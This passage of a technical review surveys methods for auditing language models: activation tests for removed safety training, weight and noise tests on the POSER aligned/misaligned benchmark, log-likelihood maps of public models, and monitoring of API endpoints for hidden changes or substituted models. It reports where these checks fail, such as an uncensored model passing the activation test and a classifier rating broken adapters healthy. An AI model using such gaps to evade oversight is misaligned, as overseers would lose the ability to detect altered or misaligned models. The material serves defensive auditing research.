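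The test, called AMS, uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair contrasts building an explosive device with building a birdhouse. The test finds the direction from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, then measures each prompt's position along it:

$$\text{separation}=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

Here the two $\mu$ are the average positions of the two groups, and $s$ is the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 10 and 2 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as lacking safety training below 2. If a trusted copy of the original model is available, a second test requires the cosine between the two models' directions to exceed 0.8 and the separation to change by less than 20%.

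Messenger applied this to 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured how often each complied with 20 harmful requests. The modified models, together with base models that never had safety training, fell into four classes.

| Effect on activations | Example | Separation | Cosine with the original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separation collapses | two base models and two uncensored models | 0.5–1.4 | varies | 75–95% |
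| separation falls and direction turns | a modified Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | as low as 0.30 | 93% |
| direction turns | a modified Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 | 0.84 on average | 100% |
| both stay about the same | an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | close to the original | 97% |

Neither test detects the last class. The uncensored Llama model's separation stayed above 4 at every layer examined, so choosing another layer would not help. The test measures whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and this model's activations still do, even though it complies with both.

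The evidence that the second test detects the modified Gemma model is also weaker than Messenger suggests. At the layer where the original Gemma's separation is greatest, the cosine is 0.83 and the separation differs by about 15%, and both figures meet the stated conditions for passing. The cosine falls to 0.70 at some layers, but a rule that uses the lowest value would need its own threshold, tested on harmless fine-tuned models.

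When Messenger recalculated the separation thresholds without the model under test, the thresholds classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Always choosing the most common category would have got seven right. Two of the four errors were arguably labelling problems. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct was labelled safety-trained, but it had a separation of only 1.39 and complied with 95% of the harmful requests.

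With only 16 pairs per concept, the measurements are imprecise. The median 95% confidence interval for separation was 3.4 wide, about as large as the passing threshold. The scores also tend to be too high because the same prompts are used to find the direction and to measure the separation along it. Using separate prompts for each step would remove this bias.

Across the 14 models, those with greater separation tended to comply less (Pearson correlation −0.55), but the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The activation scan took 10 to 40 seconds per model, while the 20 harmful requests took two to three minutes. Saving two minutes is a weak reason to skip the behavioural test, since it identified every modified model in this set. The activation scan would be more useful for models trained to pass behavioural tests, but the study included no model known to have been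 trained this way.

Weight differences might show a change that this test misses. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) summarised the singular values and directions of 38 adapters for one small Llama model. A classifier perfectly separated adapters trained against harmlessness from those trained against helpfulness, but in a test set of only five adapters. It also separated healthy adapters from harmful ones, but the two groups were trained by different methods, so the classifier may have detected the method.

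Paul then tried the classifier on adapters made without ordinary training, by inserting activation differences directly into the weights. These adapters damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text, yet the classifier rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. The result is weak evidence about realistic attacks, but it shows that a classifier trained on one kind of change can rate a broken model as healthy.

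### Noise in the weights

Watch the Weights needs the base model to find the directions that training changed, but a test using random noise would not need it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the idea that a misaligned model's behaviour depends on more delicate calculations and so changes more when its weights are disturbed.

The group measured this with local volume, an estimate of how likely randomly chosen weights are to behave like a given network. The software picks random directions in weight space and moves along each until the KL divergence from the original outputs reaches a set threshold, such as 0.01. If short moves are enough to reach the threshold, few nearby settings of the weights preserve the behaviour, and the local volume is small.

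The test used POSER, a benchmark of models deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. The best method in the original POSER study adds random noise to the activations and labels the model whose outputs change more as misaligned. EleutherAI reproduced this result with strong activation noise. With weight noise, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, the opposite of the prediction. Local volume separated the two groups poorly, whichever direction the researchers took as a sign of misalignment. The two methods still disagreed when the researchers disturbed only the layer used in the activation test.

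The group also tried to identify individual inputs on which a model behaved abnormally. The table gives the average AUC for several methods.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| local volume for each input | 0.380 |
| distance from the usual pattern of local volume measurements | 0.572 |
| distance from the usual activations | 0.741 |
| comparison with the nearest normal activations | 0.762 |
| number of active sparse autoencoder features | 0.737 |

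Reversing the local volume score would raise its AUC to only 0.62. The local volume score covers eight datasets and the others cover ten, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

EleutherAI suggests that weights are hard to interpret because they compress all the training data together. Model size may add to the problem, because in a model with 7 billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 0.00001. Random weight noise therefore barely affects the specific change that made a model misaligned, whereas Watch the Weights examines the changed directions directly. The amount of noise may also matter, because the activation method worked only with large disturbances, while the weight method stopped after a small change in the outputs. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this work and is instead studying how changes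 in the training data affect behaviour.

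## Surveys of public models: maps and family trees

Public models, unlike those in the controlled experiments, often come with little record of how their developers made them. A survey usually produces a map, which places similar models close together, and a family tree, which groups them into branches.

### Scoring fixed texts

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, compare language models without asking them to write anything. They take $N$ fixed texts and compute how probable each one is under each model. If a text $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, its log-likelihood under model $i$ is

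$$\ell_i(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_i(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The $N$ log-likelihoods form the model vector. Because the method draws no random tokens, it avoids the sampling noise that affects DKPS and LLM DNA. It can also compare models with different tokenizers, since each model assigns a probability to the whole text. However, it requires a model's probabilities for text the user chooses, which most closed services do not provide.

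Two rounds of centring follow. The first subtracts each model's average over all texts, and the second subtracts each text's average over all models. The second round leaves the distances between models unchanged and only makes the entries easier to read. If $q_i$ is the centred vector of model $i$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)\approx\frac{\lVert q_i-q_j\rVert^2}{2N}$$

The right-hand side is half the variance, across texts, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. Suppose these differences on four texts are 0.2, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.4. Their average is zero and their variance is 0.10, so the estimated divergence is 0.05. If the first model's log-likelihood were higher by 3 on every text, the estimate would still be 0.05.

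### Why a variance estimates a divergence

Let $r(x)=\ln p_i(x)-\ln p_j(x)$. By definition, the KL divergence is the average of $r$ over texts that model $i$ would write, or $\mathbb E_i[r]$. Model $j$'s probabilities for all possible texts sum to 1, which gives

$$\mathbb E_i\big[e^{-r}\big]=\sum_x p_i(x)\,\frac{p_j(x)}{p_i(x)}=1$$

When $r$ is small, $e^{-r}$ is close to $1-r+r^2/2$. Substituting this into the equation gives $\mathbb E_i[r]\approx\tfrac12\mathbb E_i[r^2]$. The average of $r$ is therefore about as small as $r^2$, so its square is negligible and $\mathbb E_i[r^2]$ is nearly the variance of $r$. The divergence is then about half that variance.

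The probe texts come from a corpus rather than from model $i$, but averaging over the corpus makes little difference if both models are close to the distribution that produced it. The approximation therefore requires the two models to be close to each other and to that distribution.

If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the KL divergence and half the variance are both 0.0050. The two measures differ much more for the models that answered "Paris" with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55. If the answers come from the 0.99 model, the divergence is 0.54 and half the variance is 0.10. If they come from the 0.55 model, the figures are 1.39 and 2.39.

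### A map of 1,018 models

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues surveyed 1,000 frequently downloaded models from a public leaderboard, each with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and 18 more from DeepSeek. Their probe set was 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, an open collection of training text. Scoring the set with a 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one GPU.

The map uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but does not preserve long distances. The map is based on the vectors before centring, so a model's position also reflects how well it predicts the texts overall.

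Models of the same type, such as Llama 2, Mistral or Gemma, tended to cluster. Models specialised in code formed their own compact region, and the texts they predicted relatively well came from GitHub and Stack Exchange. Neighbouring models tended to have similar benchmark scores.

Lists of nearest neighbours show more clearly that the distances reflect both ancestry and specialisation. The closest model to Meta's Llama 3 8B was a near-identical copy uploaded by another user. Nine of its ten nearest neighbours had Llama 3 in their names, and the tenth was bagel-8b-v1.0, whose listed base model was Llama 3 8B. For CodeGemma 2B, Google's code model, all ten nearest neighbours were code models from other developers. None was a Gemma model, although the collection included several.

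A linear model could predict benchmark scores from the vectors. Across 996 models, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.935 for school maths problems to 0.972 for science questions. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on an unfamiliar model, because the training set could include a test model's base model or another version of the same base. The DKPS experiments on benchmark scores avoided this problem by leaving out the new model's whole family.

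The choice of texts also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile gave its passages higher probabilities than expected from their benchmark scores. Centring removes a model's overall advantage on the corpus, but not its advantage on particular passages it was trained on.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

A distance on the map is hard to interpret without other distances to compare it with. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures several familiar kinds of change with the same 10,000 texts. It expresses the divergence in bits per byte, the extra bits needed to encode each byte of one model's text using the other model's probabilities.

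| Models compared | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| before and after 1,000 training steps, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| before and after 1,000 training steps, early in pretraining | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| same model trained with another random seed | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 | 0.91 |
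| different sizes of the same model | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| random pair of the same type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| random pair of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The figures for training steps, seeds and sizes come from Pythia, a set of small open models from EleutherAI. A seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. The seed comparison used only the 410-million-parameter model and left out two seeds whose training had gone wrong. The fine-tuning figures come from 66 pairs of public models.

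The distance between a fine-tuned model and its base is usually less than half the typical distance between two models of the same type. But the mean distance from the base is nearly four times the median, so a few fine-tuned models moved very far from their bases.

Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, moves a model about as far as typical fine-tuning does, so the size of a change cannot distinguish a quantised copy from a fine-tuned one. The direction might help, because among eight Llama 2 models, the shifts caused by 8-bit quantisation had an average cosine of 0.98 with one another, compared with 0.67 for models picked regardless of type.

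These numbers are more reliable as a ranking than as amounts. A divergence of 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats for a whole text, which implies that $r$ has a standard deviation of about 23, but the derivation assumes that $r$ is well below 1. Taken literally, the quantisation result would mean that an 8-bit copy needs 0.44 extra bits to encode each byte of the original's text, while the best model needs about 0.71 bits in total for each byte of the probe texts. That seems far too much for a copy that people use in place of the original.

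Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their divergence estimates and a second measure for 287 models with the same tokenizer. They computed the second measure from squared differences in the log-probabilities of single tokens, so it relies on a similar approximation and is not an independent check.

The random choice of texts seems to affect the results little. When Kishino and colleagues drew another 10,000 passages from the Pile, the divergences between checkpoints of one Pythia model correlated at 0.99 with the original ones. They did not test passages from a different kind of source.

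The same work supports the earlier case against comparing weights. Late in Pythia's training, the weights kept drifting after the model's predictions had largely settled. The squared distance between two checkpoints' weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them, while the squared distance between their log-likelihood vectors grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly doubled the squared weight distance but raised the squared log-likelihood distance by only about 15%.

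### Scoring answers to prompts

People mostly use chat models to answer questions, but passages from the Pile have no question before them. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) therefore score fixed pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Each entry of the vector is $\ln p_i(y\mid x)$, the log-probability that model $i$ assigns to the response given the prompt. Under the same closeness conditions, half the variance of the difference between two models' log-probabilities estimates the KL divergence between their response distributions, averaged over prompts.

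They used 10,000 pairs from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, to map 552 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The Qwen, Mistral and Llama families again formed separate regions. The new vectors predicted benchmark scores only slightly better than the old ones, with an average correlation of 0.901 against 0.884.

The extension also provides a better test of the approximation. Eight models generated answers to 10,000 prompts, and Oyama and colleagues estimated the divergence between each pair directly from the probabilities both models assigned to those answers. These estimates ranked the pairs in nearly the same order as the vectors did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A second test with 24 models and 1,000 prompts gave 0.83. But the vectors in the eight-model test also used the models' own answers, while the map uses ready-made responses from Tulu 3, which may be much less typical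 of what the models would generate.

Because the vectors now depend on the prompt, they can also show the effect of changing it. Adding "Let's think step by step" moved the models' vectors in a consistent direction, and so did repeating the prompt. Doing both moved them by roughly the sum of the two shifts. A comparison of two models should therefore use the same prompt format for both, since a difference in their vectors may otherwise come from the format.

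A third kind of vector subtracts the log-probability of the response when the prompt is empty:

$$\ln p_i(y\mid x)-\ln p_i(y)$$

This measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response. If a response has a log-probability of −200 alone and −120 after its prompt, the entry is 80. For SmolLM2, a small open model, the average entry on Tulu 3 rose from 78 to 112 after training on Tulu 3 data, while the average on another instruction dataset fell from 50 to 47.

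On a map of these vectors, models trained on Tulu 3 tended to lie fairly close together when the probe set also came from Tulu 3, even though their base models differed. The clustering weakened with a different probe set. This is a visual comparison of a few models, but it suggests that shared fine-tuning data can make the vectors of unrelated models more similar.

### Vectors learned from benchmark answers

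EmbedLLM, which Zhuang, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a table showing which models answered which benchmark questions correctly. It learns a vector for each model that helps predict those results. In a simple version of this idea, model $m$ has a vector $u_m$, question $k$ has a vector $w_k$, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_m^{\top}w_k}}$$

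Training adjusts both sets of vectors to fit the table. Suppose a model has the vector (2, −1), a maths question has (1, 0) and a law question has (0, 1). The predicted chance of a correct answer is then 88% for the maths question and 27% for the law question.

An invertible linear map can change both sets of vectors without changing any prediction, and the same is true of a language model's last-layer activations and token vectors. Coordinates from two separate training runs are therefore not directly comparable.

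These vectors work well for choosing a model to answer a question, but they are poor evidence of a model's origin. Two unrelated models with the same strengths can have nearly identical vectors, even if they word their answers very differently. A fine-tuned model that has lost its skill in maths can have a vector far from its base model's.

### From a genetic distance to a family tree

PhyloLM, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2025), adapts a method from population genetics. Biologists compare two populations by how common each variant of a gene is in each. PhyloLM treats models as populations, prompts as genes, and the tokens a model produces after a prompt as the variants.

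If $P_i(a\mid g)$ is how often model $i$ produces token $a$ after prompt $g$, the standard genetic similarity and distance are

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_i(a\mid g)\,P_j(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_i(a\mid g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_j(a\mid g)^2}},\qquad D_{ij}=-\ln S_{ij}$$

Suppose that, after one prompt, one model outputs "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%, while another outputs "Paris" 60% of the time and "Lyon" 40%. Their PhyloLM similarity is 0.94 and their distance is 0.06. A third model that outputs "Paris" only 20% of the time and "Lyon" 80% has a distance of 0.75 from the first. The frequencies can come from sampled text, so PhyloLM can include closed models. In the LLM DNA tests, PhyloLM was less reliable at identifying related pairs than vectors built from whole answers.

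Repeatedly joining models into larger groups turns a table of the distances between them into a tree. The simplest way to do this is a form of hierarchical clustering. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues used hierarchical clustering to build a tree of the 100 most downloaded models in their survey.

1. Join the two closest models.
2. Treat them as one group, whose distance to any other model is the average of its members' distances.
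3. Repeat until everything belongs to one group.

This can go wrong when some models have changed much more than others. Let $A$ and $C$ be two similar base models, and let $B$ and $D$ be heavily fine-tuned versions of $A$ and $C$, respectively.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Clustering joins the two base models first, because 3 is the smallest distance. Neighbour-joining, the method behind the LLM DNA tree, also considers how far each model is from all the others. With $n$ models, it joins the pair with the lowest value of

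$$Q(i,j)=(n-2)\,d(i,j)-\sum_k d(i,k)-\sum_k d(j,k)$$

The distances from $A$ add up to 14 and those from $B$ to 20, so $Q(A,B)=2\cdot5-14-20=-24$. For the two base models, $Q(A,C)=2\cdot3-14-14=-22$. The method therefore joins $A$ to its descendant $B$, and $C$ to $D$. It recovers the correct tree whenever distances add up along the branches, as they do here. Real distances between models may not add up this way. For example, if two developers fine-tune different base models on the same data, the two versions may move closer together.

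A tree of species shows living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the forks. A base model is usually still available, so it appears at a tip next to its own descendants. The distances between models don't show which came first, but release dates often can.

Merged models are a more serious problem, because they have two or more parents and a tree allows only one. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues made 36 models by mixing the weights of Llama 2 7B, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model. As the proportions changed, their vectors moved smoothly between those of the three originals. A map can show a merged model between its parents. An even mixture of two families may join a tree near the middle of the branch that connects them, where a reader would expect their common ancestor. A network that allows several parents would avoid this, but someone would first have to work out which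 models are mixtures.

### Ancestry, shared data or distillation

The seed comparison is the clearest evidence that two models can be close without one being derived from the other. Two Pythia models trained with different seeds share their data and architecture, but neither inherited weights from the other. The median divergence between such pairs was 0.12, compared with 0.40 between a fine-tuned model and its base. A rule that treated every pair closer than 0.40 as parent and child would wrongly include the Pythia pairs and miss about half of the real parent-child pairs. The comparison may exaggerate the overlap, since the Pythia models are small and were trained on the same corpus that supplied the probe texts.

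The same problem occurs with larger public models. The nearest neighbour of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was a 16-billion-parameter base model with a different architecture, at 0.19 bits per byte. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model was almost twice as far away, at 0.36. The two base models come from the same developer, so similar training data probably explains their closeness, though this cannot be confirmed from the distances.

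Distillation can also place a student model close to its teacher on the map, although the student inherits no weights. From a survey alone, distillation is hard to distinguish from two developers training on the same public dataset, especially if another model wrote the answers in that dataset.

Checking these explanations requires records of how developers made their models, and public records are incomplete. Kishino and colleagues relied on the base model named in each model's Hugging Face entry and excluded merged models, which left 66 pairs from a collection of 1,018 models. Even the popular Llama 3 8B Instruct appears in their list without a parent, although Meta made it from Llama 3 8B. Another model without a parent has a name containing "slerp", a common method of merging weights, so it was probably a merged model that the exclusion missed. Developers who fill in these records may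 also differ from those who don't, so the 66 pairs may not represent fine-tuning in general.

A survey is still a practical way to find candidates for closer study. A pair as close as Llama 3 8B and its re-uploaded copy almost certainly shares weights. For less obvious pairs, a useful baseline would be the distance between models that have similar training data but no common ancestor, such as the Pythia seeds. If a suspected pair is no closer than those models are to each other, its closeness is not evidence of shared ancestry, and comparing the weights, where they are public, is a better test.

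## Observation of deployed models: change and origin

Most people reach a language model through an API (application programming interface), a service that returns answers to prompts without giving access to the model's weights. They may want to know whether the model has changed since they last tested it, or which model it came from.

Providers have many reasons to alter a model without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list new hardware, updates to prevent misuse, and quantised or smaller models that save money. On three occasions in 2025, users of X received a version of Grok with altered hidden instructions. Infrastructure faults also degraded Claude's answers that year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that these faults went undetected for weeks, although at their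 peak they affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate. The software draws each token at random, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit $z_i$.

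The logits vary too. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round every sum, so a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Requests may also go to different machines. A monitor therefore has to compare whole distributions of answers.

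Early work used benchmarks to track changes in deployed models. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour (recounted in Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). They compared openly different releases, so the study documented drift between releases rather than a hidden change. It also took thousands of queries. A later project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

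### Testing whether two sources are the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, replaced benchmark scores with a statistical test. The user collects answers to the same prompts from an API and from a trusted reference, such as a local copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date. If $k(y,y')$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the difference between sources $P$ and $Q$ on one prompt is

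$$\mathbb E\,k(y_P,y_P')+\mathbb E\,k(y_Q,y_Q')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(y_P,y_Q)$$

This number is large when answers match others from their own source more often than they match answers from the other source. Suppose one source answers "Paris" 80% of the time and "Lyon" 20%, while the other gives the same answers 60% and 40% of the time. The average match is 0.68 within the first source, 0.52 within the second and 0.56 between the two, so the number is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain this difference. The user pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

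The measure treats each position separately, so it cannot distinguish a model that writes "red apple" and "green pear" equally often from one that writes "red pear" and "green apple" equally often.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) whose providers claimed to serve Llama models. It flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. If they used the same 5% significance level as in their simulations, only one or two flags would be expected by chance.

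### Log-probability tracking

Small changes in a model are hard to detect from sampled text. If a token's log-probability falls from −2.0 to −2.1, its probability falls from 13.5% to 12.2%, and detecting that drop from sampled tokens would take roughly 10,000 answers from each of the two dates being compared. An API that returns log-probabilities shows the shift directly, apart from noise in the logits.

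Chauvin and colleagues use this in log-probability tracking.

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", and request one token of output and the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, usually 5 to 20 of them.
2. Repeat this on both dates.
3. Average each token's log-probability on each date. If a response omits a token, use the lowest log-probability in that response.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens seen, where $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are token $i$'s two averages:

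$$S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\big|$$

5. Use a permutation test to see whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce.

A single unrelated letter is enough because fine-tuning usually changes all the weights, and so affects answers on every subject at least slightly.

In tests on five open models and 290 altered copies, the log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA training was harder for every method to detect, since one LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did. The log-probability method had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for tracking accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap, so its advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but it is clearly cheaper.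 At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

In the field, the same team monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no record of the true changes, so they required $S$ to exceed 1 and lie at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a much stricter rule than in the laboratory. An $S$ of 1 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning.

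Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. OpenAI and xAI together accounted for only 33 of the endpoints, so the difference does not show that closed models are more stable. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details, but one of them said it makes changes regularly.

### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Their next method, B3IT, needs only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely.

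Ignoring all other tokens, if the logits of the top two differ by $g$, the leading token has probability $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$ at temperature $T$. At $T=1$, widening the gap from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to only 50.2%. At $T=0.001$, the same shift raises it to 99.995%. If the gap starts at 2, a shift of 0.01 has no visible effect at low temperature, because the model already samples the leading token every time.

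Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, their measure of how detectable a small change $d$ in the gap is comes to

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

As $T$ falls, the measure grows without limit if there is an exact tie, because $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter. Otherwise, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the measure goes to zero.

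Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. The team attributes the ties to rounding and noise in the logits. B3IT finds and uses them as follows.

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference.
3. At each check, sample the five prompts three times each.
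4. For each prompt, compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. Average it over the five prompts.

If two tokens were equally common in the reference and only one now appears, the distance for that prompt is 0.5. An unchanged model also gives three identical tokens a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not reliable evidence of a change. The chance that it does so on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

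In laboratory tests on nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Gao and colleagues' test, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

The team found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change when the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. This confirmation is useful, but replacing the whole model is a far larger change than one step of fine-tuning.

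B3IT fails if the provider hides the beginning of the output. On two endpoints, the model reasoned before answering and the API did not return the reasoning, so the first token was invisible. Border inputs also differ between models, so a user may have to search for new ones after a change.

### Fixed-prompt fingerprints

Leshin and colleagues avoid that search by using the same prompts for every endpoint. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests, turns the answers into embeddings, and compares the results with a baseline. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance between the old embeddings $X$ and the new ones $Y$:

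$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same two dates. As in Gao and colleagues' test, the distance is large when answers from different dates differ more than answers from the same date. The system sums the distances over all prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test.

An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The monitor therefore combines the p-values using e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. It reports a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, and then uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

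In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the model version, the serving software, the numerical precision or the temperature. The monitor detected each change at the next fingerprint, except that a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. The tests did not include fine-tuning, so the method's sensitivity to it is unknown.

A field test compared providers of the open model Kimi-K2. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes in November 2025, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December the monitor flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

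| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT | Fixed-prompt fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must offer | log-probabilities of the top tokens | low temperature and a visible first token | text answers |
| Smallest change detected in tests | one step of fine-tuning | one step of fine-tuning | temperature lowered by 0.1 |
| Cost | $0.14 a year, hourly | $2.20 a year, hourly | 800 short requests per fingerprint |
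| Field results | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints | 8 changes on 53 endpoints | one change confirmed as a hardware switch |

The Parasail case shows why an alarm is not evidence of fine-tuning. New hardware, serving software or quantisation can also change the answers, and none of these three methods identifies the cause. In one case in the log-probability survey, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. A user of an open-weight model can narrow down the causes by running the published weights on several hardware and software set-ups and comparing each with the endpoint, but a user of a closed model needs the provider's help.

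Detecting a change in a model's behaviour is useful whatever the cause. A company that tested a model for safety in March has reason to test it again if the model's answers changed in April.

### Checking the name on the label

A new customer has no earlier record to compare with and may want to know whether the service runs the model it advertises. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers.

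They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen queries and matches the answers to a database of known models. Eleven failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. Accuracy also differed: Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs.

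Low accuracy alone does not prove that a service swapped the model, since a faulty set-up could also cause it. Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint as evidence of substitution only when it matches a specific other model, and even then as supporting evidence, not proof. A service that passes the check could still switch models later.

### Testing for a parent model

Testing whether one model was derived from another is harder than checking whether a model is the one it is claimed to be, because the test has to tolerate the same changes that monitoring is meant to detect. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect model's similarity to a possible parent with its similarity to other models.

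1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models, and record each model's most likely next token.
2. Compute how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
3. Use a z-test to check whether the agreement with the parent is significantly higher than with each control, correcting for the number of tests.
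4. Report descent only if the parent beats every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 35%. The z-score is

$$z=\frac{0.40-0.35}{\sqrt{2\cdot0.375\cdot0.625/1000}}\approx2.3$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.01, which is enough if the other controls are much further behind. With 10,000 prompts, a lead of 1.5 percentage points would also be significant.

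The z-test checks whether one model is more similar than the others, but a model trained on similar data can be more similar without being the parent. With more prompts, the test therefore finds more true descendants but also reports more false ones. Precision is the share of reported links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the test finds.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
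|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls and 3,000 prompts, it fell to 55% for the larger models (1 to 4 billion parameters) and below 10% for the smaller ones (fewer than 1 billion). The smaller group included specialised models, and a medical model will look unusually close to another medical model if all the controls are general models.

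### LLMPrint

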